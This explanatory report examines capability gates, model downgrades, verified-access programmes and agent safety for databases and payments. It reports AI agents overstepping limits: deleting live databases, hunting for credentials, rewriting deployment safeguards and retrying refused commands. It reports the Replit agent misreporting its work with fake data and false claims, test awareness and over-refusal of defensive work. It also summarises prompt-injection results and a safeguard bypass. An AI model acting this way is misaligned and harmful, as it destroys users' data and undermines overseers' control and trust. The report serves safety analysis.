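Like the original limit, the one Anthropic trained into Fable 5.2 isn't visible to a user in any single answer. But Anthropic announced it and it applies to everyone, so no researcher has to wonder whether a classifier has singled out their project. If Anthropic's own staff use the same model, they also work under the limit, which would partly answer Howard's objection.

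### OpenAI and Google

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to publish a similar gate. OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement requires only security inside the company, and Google classes AI research as a loss-of-control risk, separate from misuse.

If Anthropic is right that bans on building competing models are standard, OpenAI and Google probably have similar contract terms. Anthropic would then differ in also enforcing its ban with a classifier and telling customers so. The other two could enforce theirs in other ways, such as closing offenders' accounts.

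If a company has not published a gate, that is only weak evidence that it has none, because customers would struggle to detect a hidden limit from the answers alone. Customers learned of Anthropic's limit only because the company described it in the system card.

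## Production databases and financial systems

Anthropic's gate on AI research limits what a user can build with the model's help. A model that acts directly on a production database or payment service can also do damage that nobody asked for. No documented gate downgrades a model just because it has access to such a system. The case for such a gate depends on what goes wrong in these systems and whether a weaker model would prevent it.

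### Harmful users and costly mistakes

In cases of misuse, a person deliberately uses the model to do harm. For example, a thief who has taken over an engineer's account at the online retailer might tell the assistant to break into the payment system. In an accident, an authorised agent (a model that uses tools to work through a job in many steps) makes a serious mistake or goes beyond its instructions, such as by deleting the retailer's real orders along with the test ones.

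A downgrade reduces misuse by giving the user a less capable model. If a thief needs an unknown flaw in the payment software and the weaker model can't find one, the attack fails. But a weaker model can delete the wrong orders just as easily, so the downgrade prevents an accident only if that model is more careful.

OpenAI has two monitors on Astra, one for misuse and one for unauthorised actions. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the second monitor can also alert the customer's security team, but harmful actions can occur before it intervenes.

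Prompt injection falls between misuse and accident. An outsider hides instructions in an email or web page, and an authorised agent reads and follows them. The user has done nothing wrong, and the attacker needs a gullible agent more than a clever one. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried 1,810 of these attacks on OpenAI's models, with aims that included destroying data and making unauthorised payments. When the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27.0 per cent against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were hand-picked, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday risk. But in this test, a downgrade from Astra to Sol would have made the attacker about three times as likely to succeed.

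### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform on which an AI agent writes and operates software for its users. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, and that it also produced fake data and test results. Much of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts.

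The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion. The blogger Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

Replit's agent had permission to change the live database, and the freeze seems to have been only an instruction. A separate development database would have kept the agent's mistakes away from the real records. Replit's later fixes included this separation, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

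An AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS had already separated practice work from live work, and the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a practice version of the live system.

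According to a post on bubbles.town, a site that republishes blogs, the agent's login details didn't match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. This required an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of live storage. The agent used it and deleted the production database.

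Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the live data, and its interface let a single call erase both without confirmation. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed these surrounding systems more than the model. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's public incident monitor entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, and Railway later restored the missing data from off-site copies, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

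PocketOS lacked several safeguards that do not depend on the choice of model. A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion. A confirmation step would have given someone a chance to stop it, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it easy to reverse.

A gate would probably have done little to prevent the deletion. The task was routine, so a classifier for dangerous subjects was unlikely to flag it, and a weaker model would have found the same token in the same file. Perhaps a less resourceful agent would have given up when the login failed, but nobody has published a rerun of the task with other models. The deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for a person to read an alert and respond, so a useful check has to come before the command runs.

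### Is a weaker model safer with the same permissions?

Downgrading to a weaker model could plausibly reduce or increase the risk of damage. A weaker model finds fewer ways around an obstacle, so it may stop where a stronger one would search for an access token. But it also misreads more instructions and loses track of more details, which can lead it to delete the wrong table.

OpenAI compared Astra with the three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the largest, and the smaller, cheaper Terra and Luna. The models did tasks such as email, project management and sales in realistic office applications. OpenAI designed the tasks to make mistakes likely, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. It ran them with and without the default confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval,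 such as before a purchase.

| Outcome in OpenAI's tests | Luna | Terra | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm, no policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unauthorised transaction, no policy | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Destructive action, no policy | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Any unintended harm, with policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction, with policy | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
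| Destructive action, with policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(Some transaction rates are higher than the overall rates, presumably because OpenAI calculated them only on tasks where a transaction was possible.)

Astra is the most capable of the four models and did the least harm. On these figures, downgrading from Astra to any of the others would have increased unauthorised transactions. But downgrading from Sol to the smaller Terra would have reduced them, so ability alone doesn't explain the results. OpenAI says it trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow the confirmation policy. This training may matter more than the model's size.

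The policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent, close to Astra's rate of 6.8 per cent without it. With the policy, Astra's advantage over Terra on this measure shrank to 0.3 percentage points. OpenAI gives no margins of error for these rates, so a gap that small may be due to chance.

A second comparison used 54,218 real tasks OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final turn, then had Astra and Sol each produce that turn while another model simulated the tools' replies. An automated monitor checked for severe misbehaviour, meaning actions a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063 per cent of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135 per cent).

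Some of Astra's 34 cases involved live systems. When a safeguard allowed deployments only from the main version of the code, Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception. In another case, Astra's request to add users to a practice workspace through the normal route was refused, so it prepared an administrative connection to write to the underlying database. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, the behaviour that led to the loss at PocketOS.

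Astra may also have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested. Its written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model's reasoning showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe flags than Sol. That makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a model's written reasoning may not include everything that affects its behaviour.

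An outside test by the UK AI Security Institute was less favourable. It put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. A more explicit ban reduced this to 2 of 500. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be fake, so it is unclear whether it would act the same way on a real network. Still, careful handling of office payments doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the rules when breaking them would help with a hard task.

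#### Evidence from other models

Older results also show no steady trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model must finish a task without overwriting data and changes that testers have put in its way. The older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 on avoiding overwrites, while Sol scored 0.83, Terra 0.81 and Luna 0.73. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards". OpenAI used to rely on extra cautionary instructions to address this problem but has since trained the caution into the model, which may explain some of the drop.

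Within the GPT-5.6 family, however, the smaller models did worse. The gap was wider when the model also had to complete the task correctly, with scores of 0.44 for Sol, 0.37 for Terra and 0.32 for Luna. OpenAI lets ChatGPT and Codex users choose to retry a prompt on a less capable model when Sol's safeguards interfere. An engineer who moved a harmless database job from Sol to Luna this way would get a model more likely to overwrite something.

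OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though the company still considered the rates low. In that respect, an older model could be safer.

Anthropic's models show smaller differences. In tests of general behaviour, Anthropic found Mythos 5, and therefore Fable 5, roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, so accidents are not clearly more or less likely when Fable 5 hands a request to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it represented these actions as out of bounds while taking them.

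Later Anthropic results suggest that newer models do not always behave better. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 misbehaved slightly more overall than one of its Opus models. It judged the risk from Sonnet 5's own misbehaviour to be very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Neither assessment covers databases or payments separately.

Given the same permissions, the weaker model is therefore safer in some pairs of models but not in others. A company considering a downgrade would have to compare the two models on its own tasks, with the instructions and tools they would have in real use.

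### When a downgrade pays

A downgrade is worth making when the misuse it prevents would cost more than the accidents it adds:

misuse attempts × drop in success rate × loss per success > legitimate jobs × rise in accident rate × cost per accident

Both sides of the condition include only work that the gate sends to the weaker model. If that model is more careful than the stronger one, the right side is negative, and the downgrade is worthwhile even if nobody attempts misuse. If the misuse takes no special ability, both models succeed at it equally often, and the left side is zero. The condition leaves out the value lost when the weaker model works slowly or badly, which would further weaken the case for the downgrade.

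Suppose the online retailer has an agent that pays suppliers and issues refunds, and the company is considering a gate that hands all of this work to a weaker model. All the numbers here are invented:

- The agent handles 50,000 legitimate payments a year.
- The stronger model makes 4 costly errors per 10,000 payments and the weaker one makes 7. An error costs $400 on average.
- Thieves try to defraud the company through the agent 10 times a year. They succeed 30 per cent of the time with the stronger model and 20 per cent with the weaker one. A successful fraud costs $5,000.

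The two accident rates have about the same ratio as Astra's and Sol's rates of unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's tests with the confirmation policy. The accident rates are about a hundred times lower than the test rates because OpenAI designed its tasks to provoke mistakes, but the factor of a hundred is a guess.

The downgrade prevents one fraud a year (10 attempts × 0.10), which saves $5,000. It also adds 15 accidents (50,000 × 0.0003), which cost $6,000, so the company loses a net $1,000 a year.

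A small change in the assumptions can reverse the result. With 20 fraud attempts a year, the downgrade would prevent $10,000 in fraud losses and still add only $6,000 in accident losses. But if the thief uses a stolen account to request a refund to their own card, the downgrade doesn't stop them, and the company still loses the $6,000 to accidents.

A limit in the payment service can reduce both kinds of loss. Suppose the service holds every payment above $200 until an employee approves it, and reviewers catch all the large errors and frauds. No single failure can then cost more than $200. If one payment in ten is above the limit and each approval takes a minute at $30 an hour, the reviews cost $2,500 a year.

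| Yearly cost (invented figures) | Accidents | Fraud | Approvals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, no new limit | $8,000 | $15,000 | None | $23,000 |
| Weaker model, no new limit | $14,000 | $10,000 | None | $24,000 |
| Stronger model with approval above $200 | Up to $4,000 | Up to $600 | $2,500 | Up to $7,100 |

The real saving would be smaller, because staff approve some bad payments and a thief who knows the limit can split a large theft into many small ones unless the service also caps the daily total. But the approval step would still be worthwhile after many such failures, while the downgrade only roughly broke even on these numbers, even without counting the loss of quality.

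### Alternatives to a weaker model

When a task only requires reading data, a company can give the agent a read-only copy of the database. The retailer's engineer could search last night's copy for missing orders without any chance of deleting the originals. The copy is slightly out of date, and an agent that can read customers' addresses can still disclose them. The company could prevent this by leaving the addresses out of the copy.

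Each job that changes data needs its own login with only the permissions it requires. PocketOS's practice environment was of little use because the agent could reach a token for the live system. The company also has to keep other credentials out of any file the agent can open. This may become more important with newer models, given how often Astra searched for credentials.

For payments, the equivalent is a spending limit that the payment service enforces. The service can also restrict the agent to suppliers that staff have already approved, which would block the thief's refund to a new card regardless of the amount.

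When a job requires an irreversible action, the agent can wait for a person's approval before taking it. The confirmation policy in OpenAI's tests instructs the model to wait, so it works only as well as the model follows it. With the policy in place, Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 per cent of the tests. A payment service that holds the money until someone approves the payment doesn't depend on the model following instructions. However, someone who sees a hundred harmless requests a day may tire of checking them and approve a harmful one, so it makes sense to reserve approval for actions such as deletions, large payments and changes to the agent's own permissions.

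OpenAI has an automated version for Codex, called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands before they run and can block them. When OpenAI tested how its models react to a refusal, Sol tried to get around it in 5 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. In tests on made-up cases, the reviewing model was somewhat less reliable at catching forbidden actions when it was unclear what the user had authorised.

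#### Switching to a more careful model

A gate could also hand risky work to a model that is better at handling it. In 2025 OpenAI said it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those about emotional distress, to a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before answering, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said it would do this because reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. In September, Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, confirmed that testing had begun (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system switches models one message at a time, and ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks.

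Both statements cover only sensitive conversations, but a company could apply the same idea to databases and payments. If the retailer normally used Terra to save money, it could send payment jobs to Astra, which made the fewest unauthorised transactions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reflects similar priorities. The company regards alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend, as the main way to prevent harmful actions, and monitoring as an additional layer.

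The drawback is that the most careful model may also be the most dangerous if misused. Astra is OpenAI's best model at finding security flaws, so a thief with a stolen account would prefer it too. A gate that responds to accidents by switching to a stronger model, and to misuse by switching to a weaker one, has to distinguish between them. A spending limit doesn't need to, because it stops an excessive payment whether the cause is theft or a misunderstanding.

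### How banks limit their own agents

Several large and mid-sized US banks tightened limits on their AI agents after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters story from 23 November, describes the changes based on unnamed banking and industry sources. No bank had suffered such an incident, but all the major US banks use agents, including in payments and wealth management. Several set up internal teams to check their own systems for similar weaknesses.

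Most of the changes are to permissions. The banks restrict which credentials an agent gets and which systems it can reach, and they keep testing environments apart from daily operations. They also keep passwords and activity records out of the agent's reach, so it can't alter the evidence of what it did. One source said banks have to record which systems an agent used, what it did there and whether a person approved it. Some of these controls already existed, and the banks have since tested or extended them.

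The banks also limit how long an agent can keep working. OpenAI's tests of "dots", its always-on agents built on Astra, lend this some support. OpenAI gave a dot a first task, several related tasks and then a final one, often changing what it was allowed to do along the way without saying so. The agent moderately overstepped its authority in 8.6 per cent of samples with five tasks in between, and in 19.7 per cent with ten. None of the samples involved severe harm. In a separate test, someone explicitly changed the agent's permissions during a task, and it adapted correctly in all 17 cases. This suggests that the agent has difficulty working out unstated limits.

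The banks are reviewing "kill switches" that cut an agent off from other systems if it goes wrong and identify any processes it has started. Shutting down an agent can interrupt the bank's work, so they are testing backup processes for functions such as loan processing and fraud detection. The retailer would face the same problem if a gate stopped its database migration halfway, but the bank's problem is more urgent because it can't leave fraud checks off overnight.

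None of the measures in the Reuters story is an automatic switch to a weaker model. Reuters presents them as the banks' own decisions and cites no regulator's rule on which model an agent may use or when that model may change. One source concluded that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from doing something unwanted. Such instructions had already failed to stop an agent during the code freeze at Replit.

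According to another source, the Hugging Face incident discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. Staying with an older model is in effect a permanent downgrade, with the same trade-off. A thief can't use the newest model's hacking skills, and the bank avoids a model whose faults are less familiar. But the OpenAI models in the incident ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a released model would behave. On OpenAI's figures, a bank that kept Sol to avoid Astra would have an agent more likely to make an unauthorised payment.

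## False alarms, verified users and the choice of threshold

A bank can refuse to adopt a new model, but the developer has to decide how cautious a gate should be for everyone who adopts it. A stricter gate stops more misuse but also interrupts more legitimate work. Since June 2026, Anthropic has reported three large cuts in interruptions on its Fable models, all measured in its own tests. Anthropic and its main rivals have also begun to relax restrictions for vetted users.

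### Why no threshold suits everyone

A gate flags a request when the classifier's score passes the threshold, so a lower threshold makes a stricter gate. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, because a security tester and an attacker can type the same words, so no threshold separates the two without mistakes. The scores in this table are invented.

| Request | Who is asking | Score | Threshold 80 | Threshold 60 | Threshold 30 |
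|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware for a hospital's network | A criminal | 95 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| An exploit for the shop's login page | The retailer's engineer | 70 | Allowed | Flagged | Flagged |
| An exploit for the shop's login page | A thief posing as an engineer | 70 | Allowed | Flagged | Flagged |
| A check of the login code for weaknesses | The retailer's engineer | 40 | Allowed | Allowed | Flagged |
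| How a password reset works | A student | 10 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

At a threshold of 80, the thief gets the exploit. At 60, neither the thief nor the engineer gets it. At 30, the engineer also loses a routine code check, and the gate catches no additional misuse among these five requests.

The lower threshold helps when attackers disguise what they want. If the thief rewords the request and its score drops to 45, a threshold of 30 still catches it, but a threshold of 60 doesn't. For this reason, Anthropic deliberately flags a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin. It made the cyber margin on Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, and expects many attempts to get around the gate to get no further than the margin, where requests are still flagged.

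A developer that wants fewer false alarms has four options. It can raise the threshold and miss more misuse. It can train a better classifier that gives different scores to requests the old one scored alike. It can decide that some kind of work is acceptable and stop flagging it. Or it can exempt people it has vetted, the only option that distinguishes an engineer from a thief when their requests are identical.

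When a developer announces that its gate now fires less often, the number alone doesn't reveal which of these it did.

### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic has published more of these numbers than its rivals, but each one counts something different.

| Date (2026) | Model | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback |
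| August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session, compared with Fable 5's earlier safeguards |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer | All blocks, compared with Fable 5.1 |

The June figure came from what Anthropic called early data. It includes sessions where the gate fired correctly, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also counts a session with one fallback the same as a session with ten.

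#### The biology revision

The August cut came from a retrained classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. Anthropic expected the change to help most with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or what might be causing a symptom, and also to help healthcare professionals more with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the gate, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

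Anthropic estimated that total fallbacks across all subjects fell by 67, 55, 17 and 7 per cent in four of its products. The reductions probably differed because people use the products for different things. If biology fallbacks fell by 85 per cent in each product and nothing else changed, biology had caused almost four-fifths of all fallbacks in the first product and about a twelfth in the last before the revision. Regular users of the last product might not have noticed the change.

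Anthropic measured these cuts itself. It also verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but didn't report how often the classifier missed such content before or after the change. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell whether the cuts came entirely from a classifier that was better at telling requests apart or partly from Anthropic accepting more risk.

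The description of the 85 per cent figure has also changed. In August it covered all biology fallbacks. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, it covered harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions can both be accurate only if nearly all the fallbacks before the revision were harmless requests of that kind. That is possible, because Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology blocked.

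#### The cyber revisions

Part of September's 60 per cent cut came from a change in the rules. Anthropic began to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. It had previously counted this among the ambiguous tasks that its classifiers were meant to stop, so flagging such a request was correct under the old rules, even if the user was harmless. Anthropic nevertheless describes the improvement as 60 per cent fewer false positives in one passage and 60 per cent fewer interventions in another. Penetration testing, exploit writing and the search for flaws in compiled programs (software without readable source code) still go to an Opus model.

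Help Net Security reports that cyber blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by 40 per cent with Fable 5.2, and Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. If both cyber cuts applied in full to the same programmer, that programmer would see about 16 per cent as many interventions as on Fable 5 (0.4 × 0.4). The true combined figure could be quite different, because the September figure is an average for Claude Code and the November figure comes from early testing across three products.

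The technology writer Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, points out that the overall 55% reduction comes from Anthropic's own trials and isn't the probability that a given request will pass. He mentions an independent evaluation in which Fable 5.2 handed a defensive request, for a plan to harden an application against attack, to another model. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it suggests that the gate still catches some legitimate users.

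### The suspension and return of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was responding to a single report, in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

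A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of US export controls of this kind and noted Anthropic's complaint that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

Anthropic disagreed that the weakness was serious. With the bypass, Fable 5 identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating one. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access only to a borderline task that the gate blocked as a precaution.

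Anthropic still trained a stricter classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

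#### Did Fable 5 get worse at coding?

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish how many more. The newsletter AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that the model's overall score on a benchmark called Apex Sway was about 10 points lower than in June. Scores fell most on observability tasks, which involve tracing what a running program is doing, and held up better on tasks that connect pieces of software. This is a second-hand report of one benchmark, but one would expect this pattern if the gate was interrupting debugging.

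There is also an unconfirmed claim that the model's score on a debugging benchmark fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after its return. This shouldn't be treated as a measure of the damage. A score can fall that far because of how the tester counts interrupted tasks. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 and 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, it gave zero for any task where the safeguards intervened. On most other benchmarks, it let the fallback model finish the task and counted the result. A tester who used the first method on debugging tasks could record a large drop, while a programmer with automatic switching would get an answer from Opus 4.8 and see a much smaller decline.

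#### The pressure on a developer

The June episode gave Anthropic a strong reason to err on the strict side. Every customer lost access to the model for almost three weeks because of a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. The extra false alarms that followed each took a little time from many different programmers. A developer that expects punishment for a visible miss but only complaints about false alarms will tend to set a lower threshold than its users would choose.

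Even so, Anthropic partly relaxed its restrictions within about two months of Fable 5's return. It allowed Fable 5.1 to search for vulnerabilities, which is broadly the kind of help that the Amazon researchers had obtained. Perhaps the new classifiers had become good enough to allow these searches while still blocking exploits. The original rule may also have been stricter than the risk warranted.

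Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security said in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* that the shutdown had led many more people to plan for disruption, for example by using a mix of frontier, older and open models. If the retailer has already tested a fallback model, it could also use that model when a government order removes the main one.

### Who gets verified access

Verifying users lets a developer keep a strict threshold for unverified users and relax it for people whose work it has checked. Verified-access programmes cover cybersecurity and, at Anthropic, biology.

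#### Anthropic's cyber programme

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is free, and professionals can apply if their defensive work overlaps with what an attacker might do. The security company Cycode, which has joined, explains that Anthropic sorts the blocked activities into two groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, stay blocked for everyone, but approved applicants can unlock high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability to prove that it is real.

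Approval applies to particular accounts and purposes. In one approval email from September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic says it has adjusted the safeguards on the listed accounts to allow the cyber uses the applicant described. The retailer's engineer could presumably apply for approval to test the shop's own login page. Anthropic would still have to work out whose login page the engineer was testing on a given day.

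Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a website about software security, describes a researcher whom the safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. This was a single case from the programme's first weeks, so it is weak evidence of the usual wait.

At first the programme had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic planned to add more dual-use work, including sorting and confirming reported vulnerabilities, and later the Mythos models. *Cyber Verification Program*, an Anthropic help page updated on 6 October, now lists three tiers, starting with Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Applicants need a paid plan, a billed developer account or access through a cloud platform. In July Anthropic also required members to let it retain their data, which would have excluded organisations that don't allow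 suppliers to keep any.

Companies can get some of the benefit without joining the cyber programme. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs, has run on a Mythos model since August, and enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it without being verified. Anthropic limits what the model does in this product instead of checking who is using it. The retailer could have its own code scanned this way, but the product isn't a general-purpose assistant that will write whatever exploit the engineer describes.

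#### Anthropic's life-science programme

The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals a version of the models with looser biology safeguards but all other safeguards in place. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop the programme's access to Mythos 5.1. In late summer the first participants had only just enrolled, and Anthropic said other biology and chemistry researchers would remain limited to its Opus models for now. In September IntuitionLabs, which writes about AI in the life sciences, described the programme as invitation-only.

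By November, Anthropic was inviting organisations in biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, but this still seems to leave out researchers who work alone. In September it had also limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations while it discussed wider access with the government. A virologist in Nairobi or Lyon might have to do the same work as an American participant on a weaker model.

#### OpenAI and Google

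On 30 April 2026, OpenAI tightened an earlier programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, by restricting its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders. For Astra, OpenAI planned to give the advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and then extend them through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The Daybreak Blue configuration is considerably more capable than the version ordinary customers receive, and OpenAI's published results for Astra on building exploits come from that configuration. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the purpose as defensive but doesn't set out the conditions for joining.

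Google lists its Fairwind programme as the trusted-access part of Gemini 4 Argon's safeguards. It is unclear how Google decides which cyber defenders to trust, or whether members keep any extra abilities once paying customers have the model too.

| Programme | Who can get in | What it unlocks | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Defensive security professionals with paid access | Dual-use cyber work, in three tiers | Free users |
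| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists; organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 | Professional biology research and development | Probably researchers without an organisation |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defenders, after a small group of testers | Astra's advanced cyber abilities | Ordinary customers |
| Google, Fairwind | Trusted cyber defenders | Early access to Argon | Unclear |

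### Do the restrictions favour attackers?

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, argues that defenders face a "safety penalty" that attackers avoid. When a model refuses to take apart a piece of malware, the analyst has to do it by hand, possibly while an attack is under way. An attacker can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's gate. Talos names GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as capable models with far fewer restrictions.

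Talos's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Talos writes that Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help with the forensic work, and that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and it could switch at short notice, but most companies couldn't. Talos doesn't specify whether a classifier stopped the request or the model declined because of its training. If training caused the refusal, a higher threshold on the gate would have made no difference.

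Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users were looking to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). His business benefits when customers use several models, but the complaint is consistent with what Talos describes.

The developers accept that their safeguards can obstruct legitimate work. OpenAI admitted that Astra's checks could hinder defensive security work, and expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. Anthropic argues that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

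Anthropic has also tried other ways to get its strongest models to defenders. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security and would come to other firms' defence tools. It also announced a $35 million fund to secure open-source software, which benefits defenders who never apply for anything.

The disagreement is about how far the restricted models are ahead of the open ones. If they are well ahead, a gate denies attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere. But if the open models have nearly caught up, as Talos believes, the gate mainly inconveniences people who obey the rules.

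For some tasks, Anthropic's own evidence supports Talos. In June, the company argued that the bypass was minor because weaker models, including another developer's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. That is a good reason not to panic about the bypass, but it also means the gate had been withholding help that an attacker could easily have found elsewhere.

The restricted models do seem to offer more on harder tasks. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in scans of the Firefox browser. Anthropic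 chose to publish these favourable examples, and none compares Mythos with an open model on writing exploits, where the gate matters most. Even so, an attacker would probably prefer Mythos to GLM-5.2.

The complaint is therefore most convincing for work that open models can already do and defenders need done quickly, such as reading logs or explaining known malware, and least convincing for building new exploits against well-protected systems. Anthropic has moved towards separating these kinds of work by allowing the search for vulnerabilities on Fable 5.1 while keeping exploits behind the gate.

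Verified access helps only defenders who apply before they need it. Even same-day approval is slow for a company that has just discovered an intruder. Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and arrange an alternative in advance. One option it suggests is a gateway that detects refusals and sends the refused requests to a smaller, unrestricted model that the company runs itself. This resembles Anthropic's fallback, except that the customer chooses the second model and that model has no gate. The company then has to maintain two systems and keep its own staff from misusing the unrestricted one.

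### Could verification work for databases, AI research and finance?

Checking a person's identity helps when the danger comes from bad intentions and well-intentioned people are easy to recognise. The cyber and biology programmes more or less meet both conditions. Production databases, machine-learning research and financial systems meet them to different degrees.

Database administrators face no special gate that verification could lift, and vetting them wouldn't prevent a mistaken command. The company that owns the database already knows who they are and can set their permissions directly. Outside verification becomes useful when database work overlaps with security, for example when an administrator wants to test whether an attacker could reach customer records. The existing cyber programme should be able to handle such cases without a new category.

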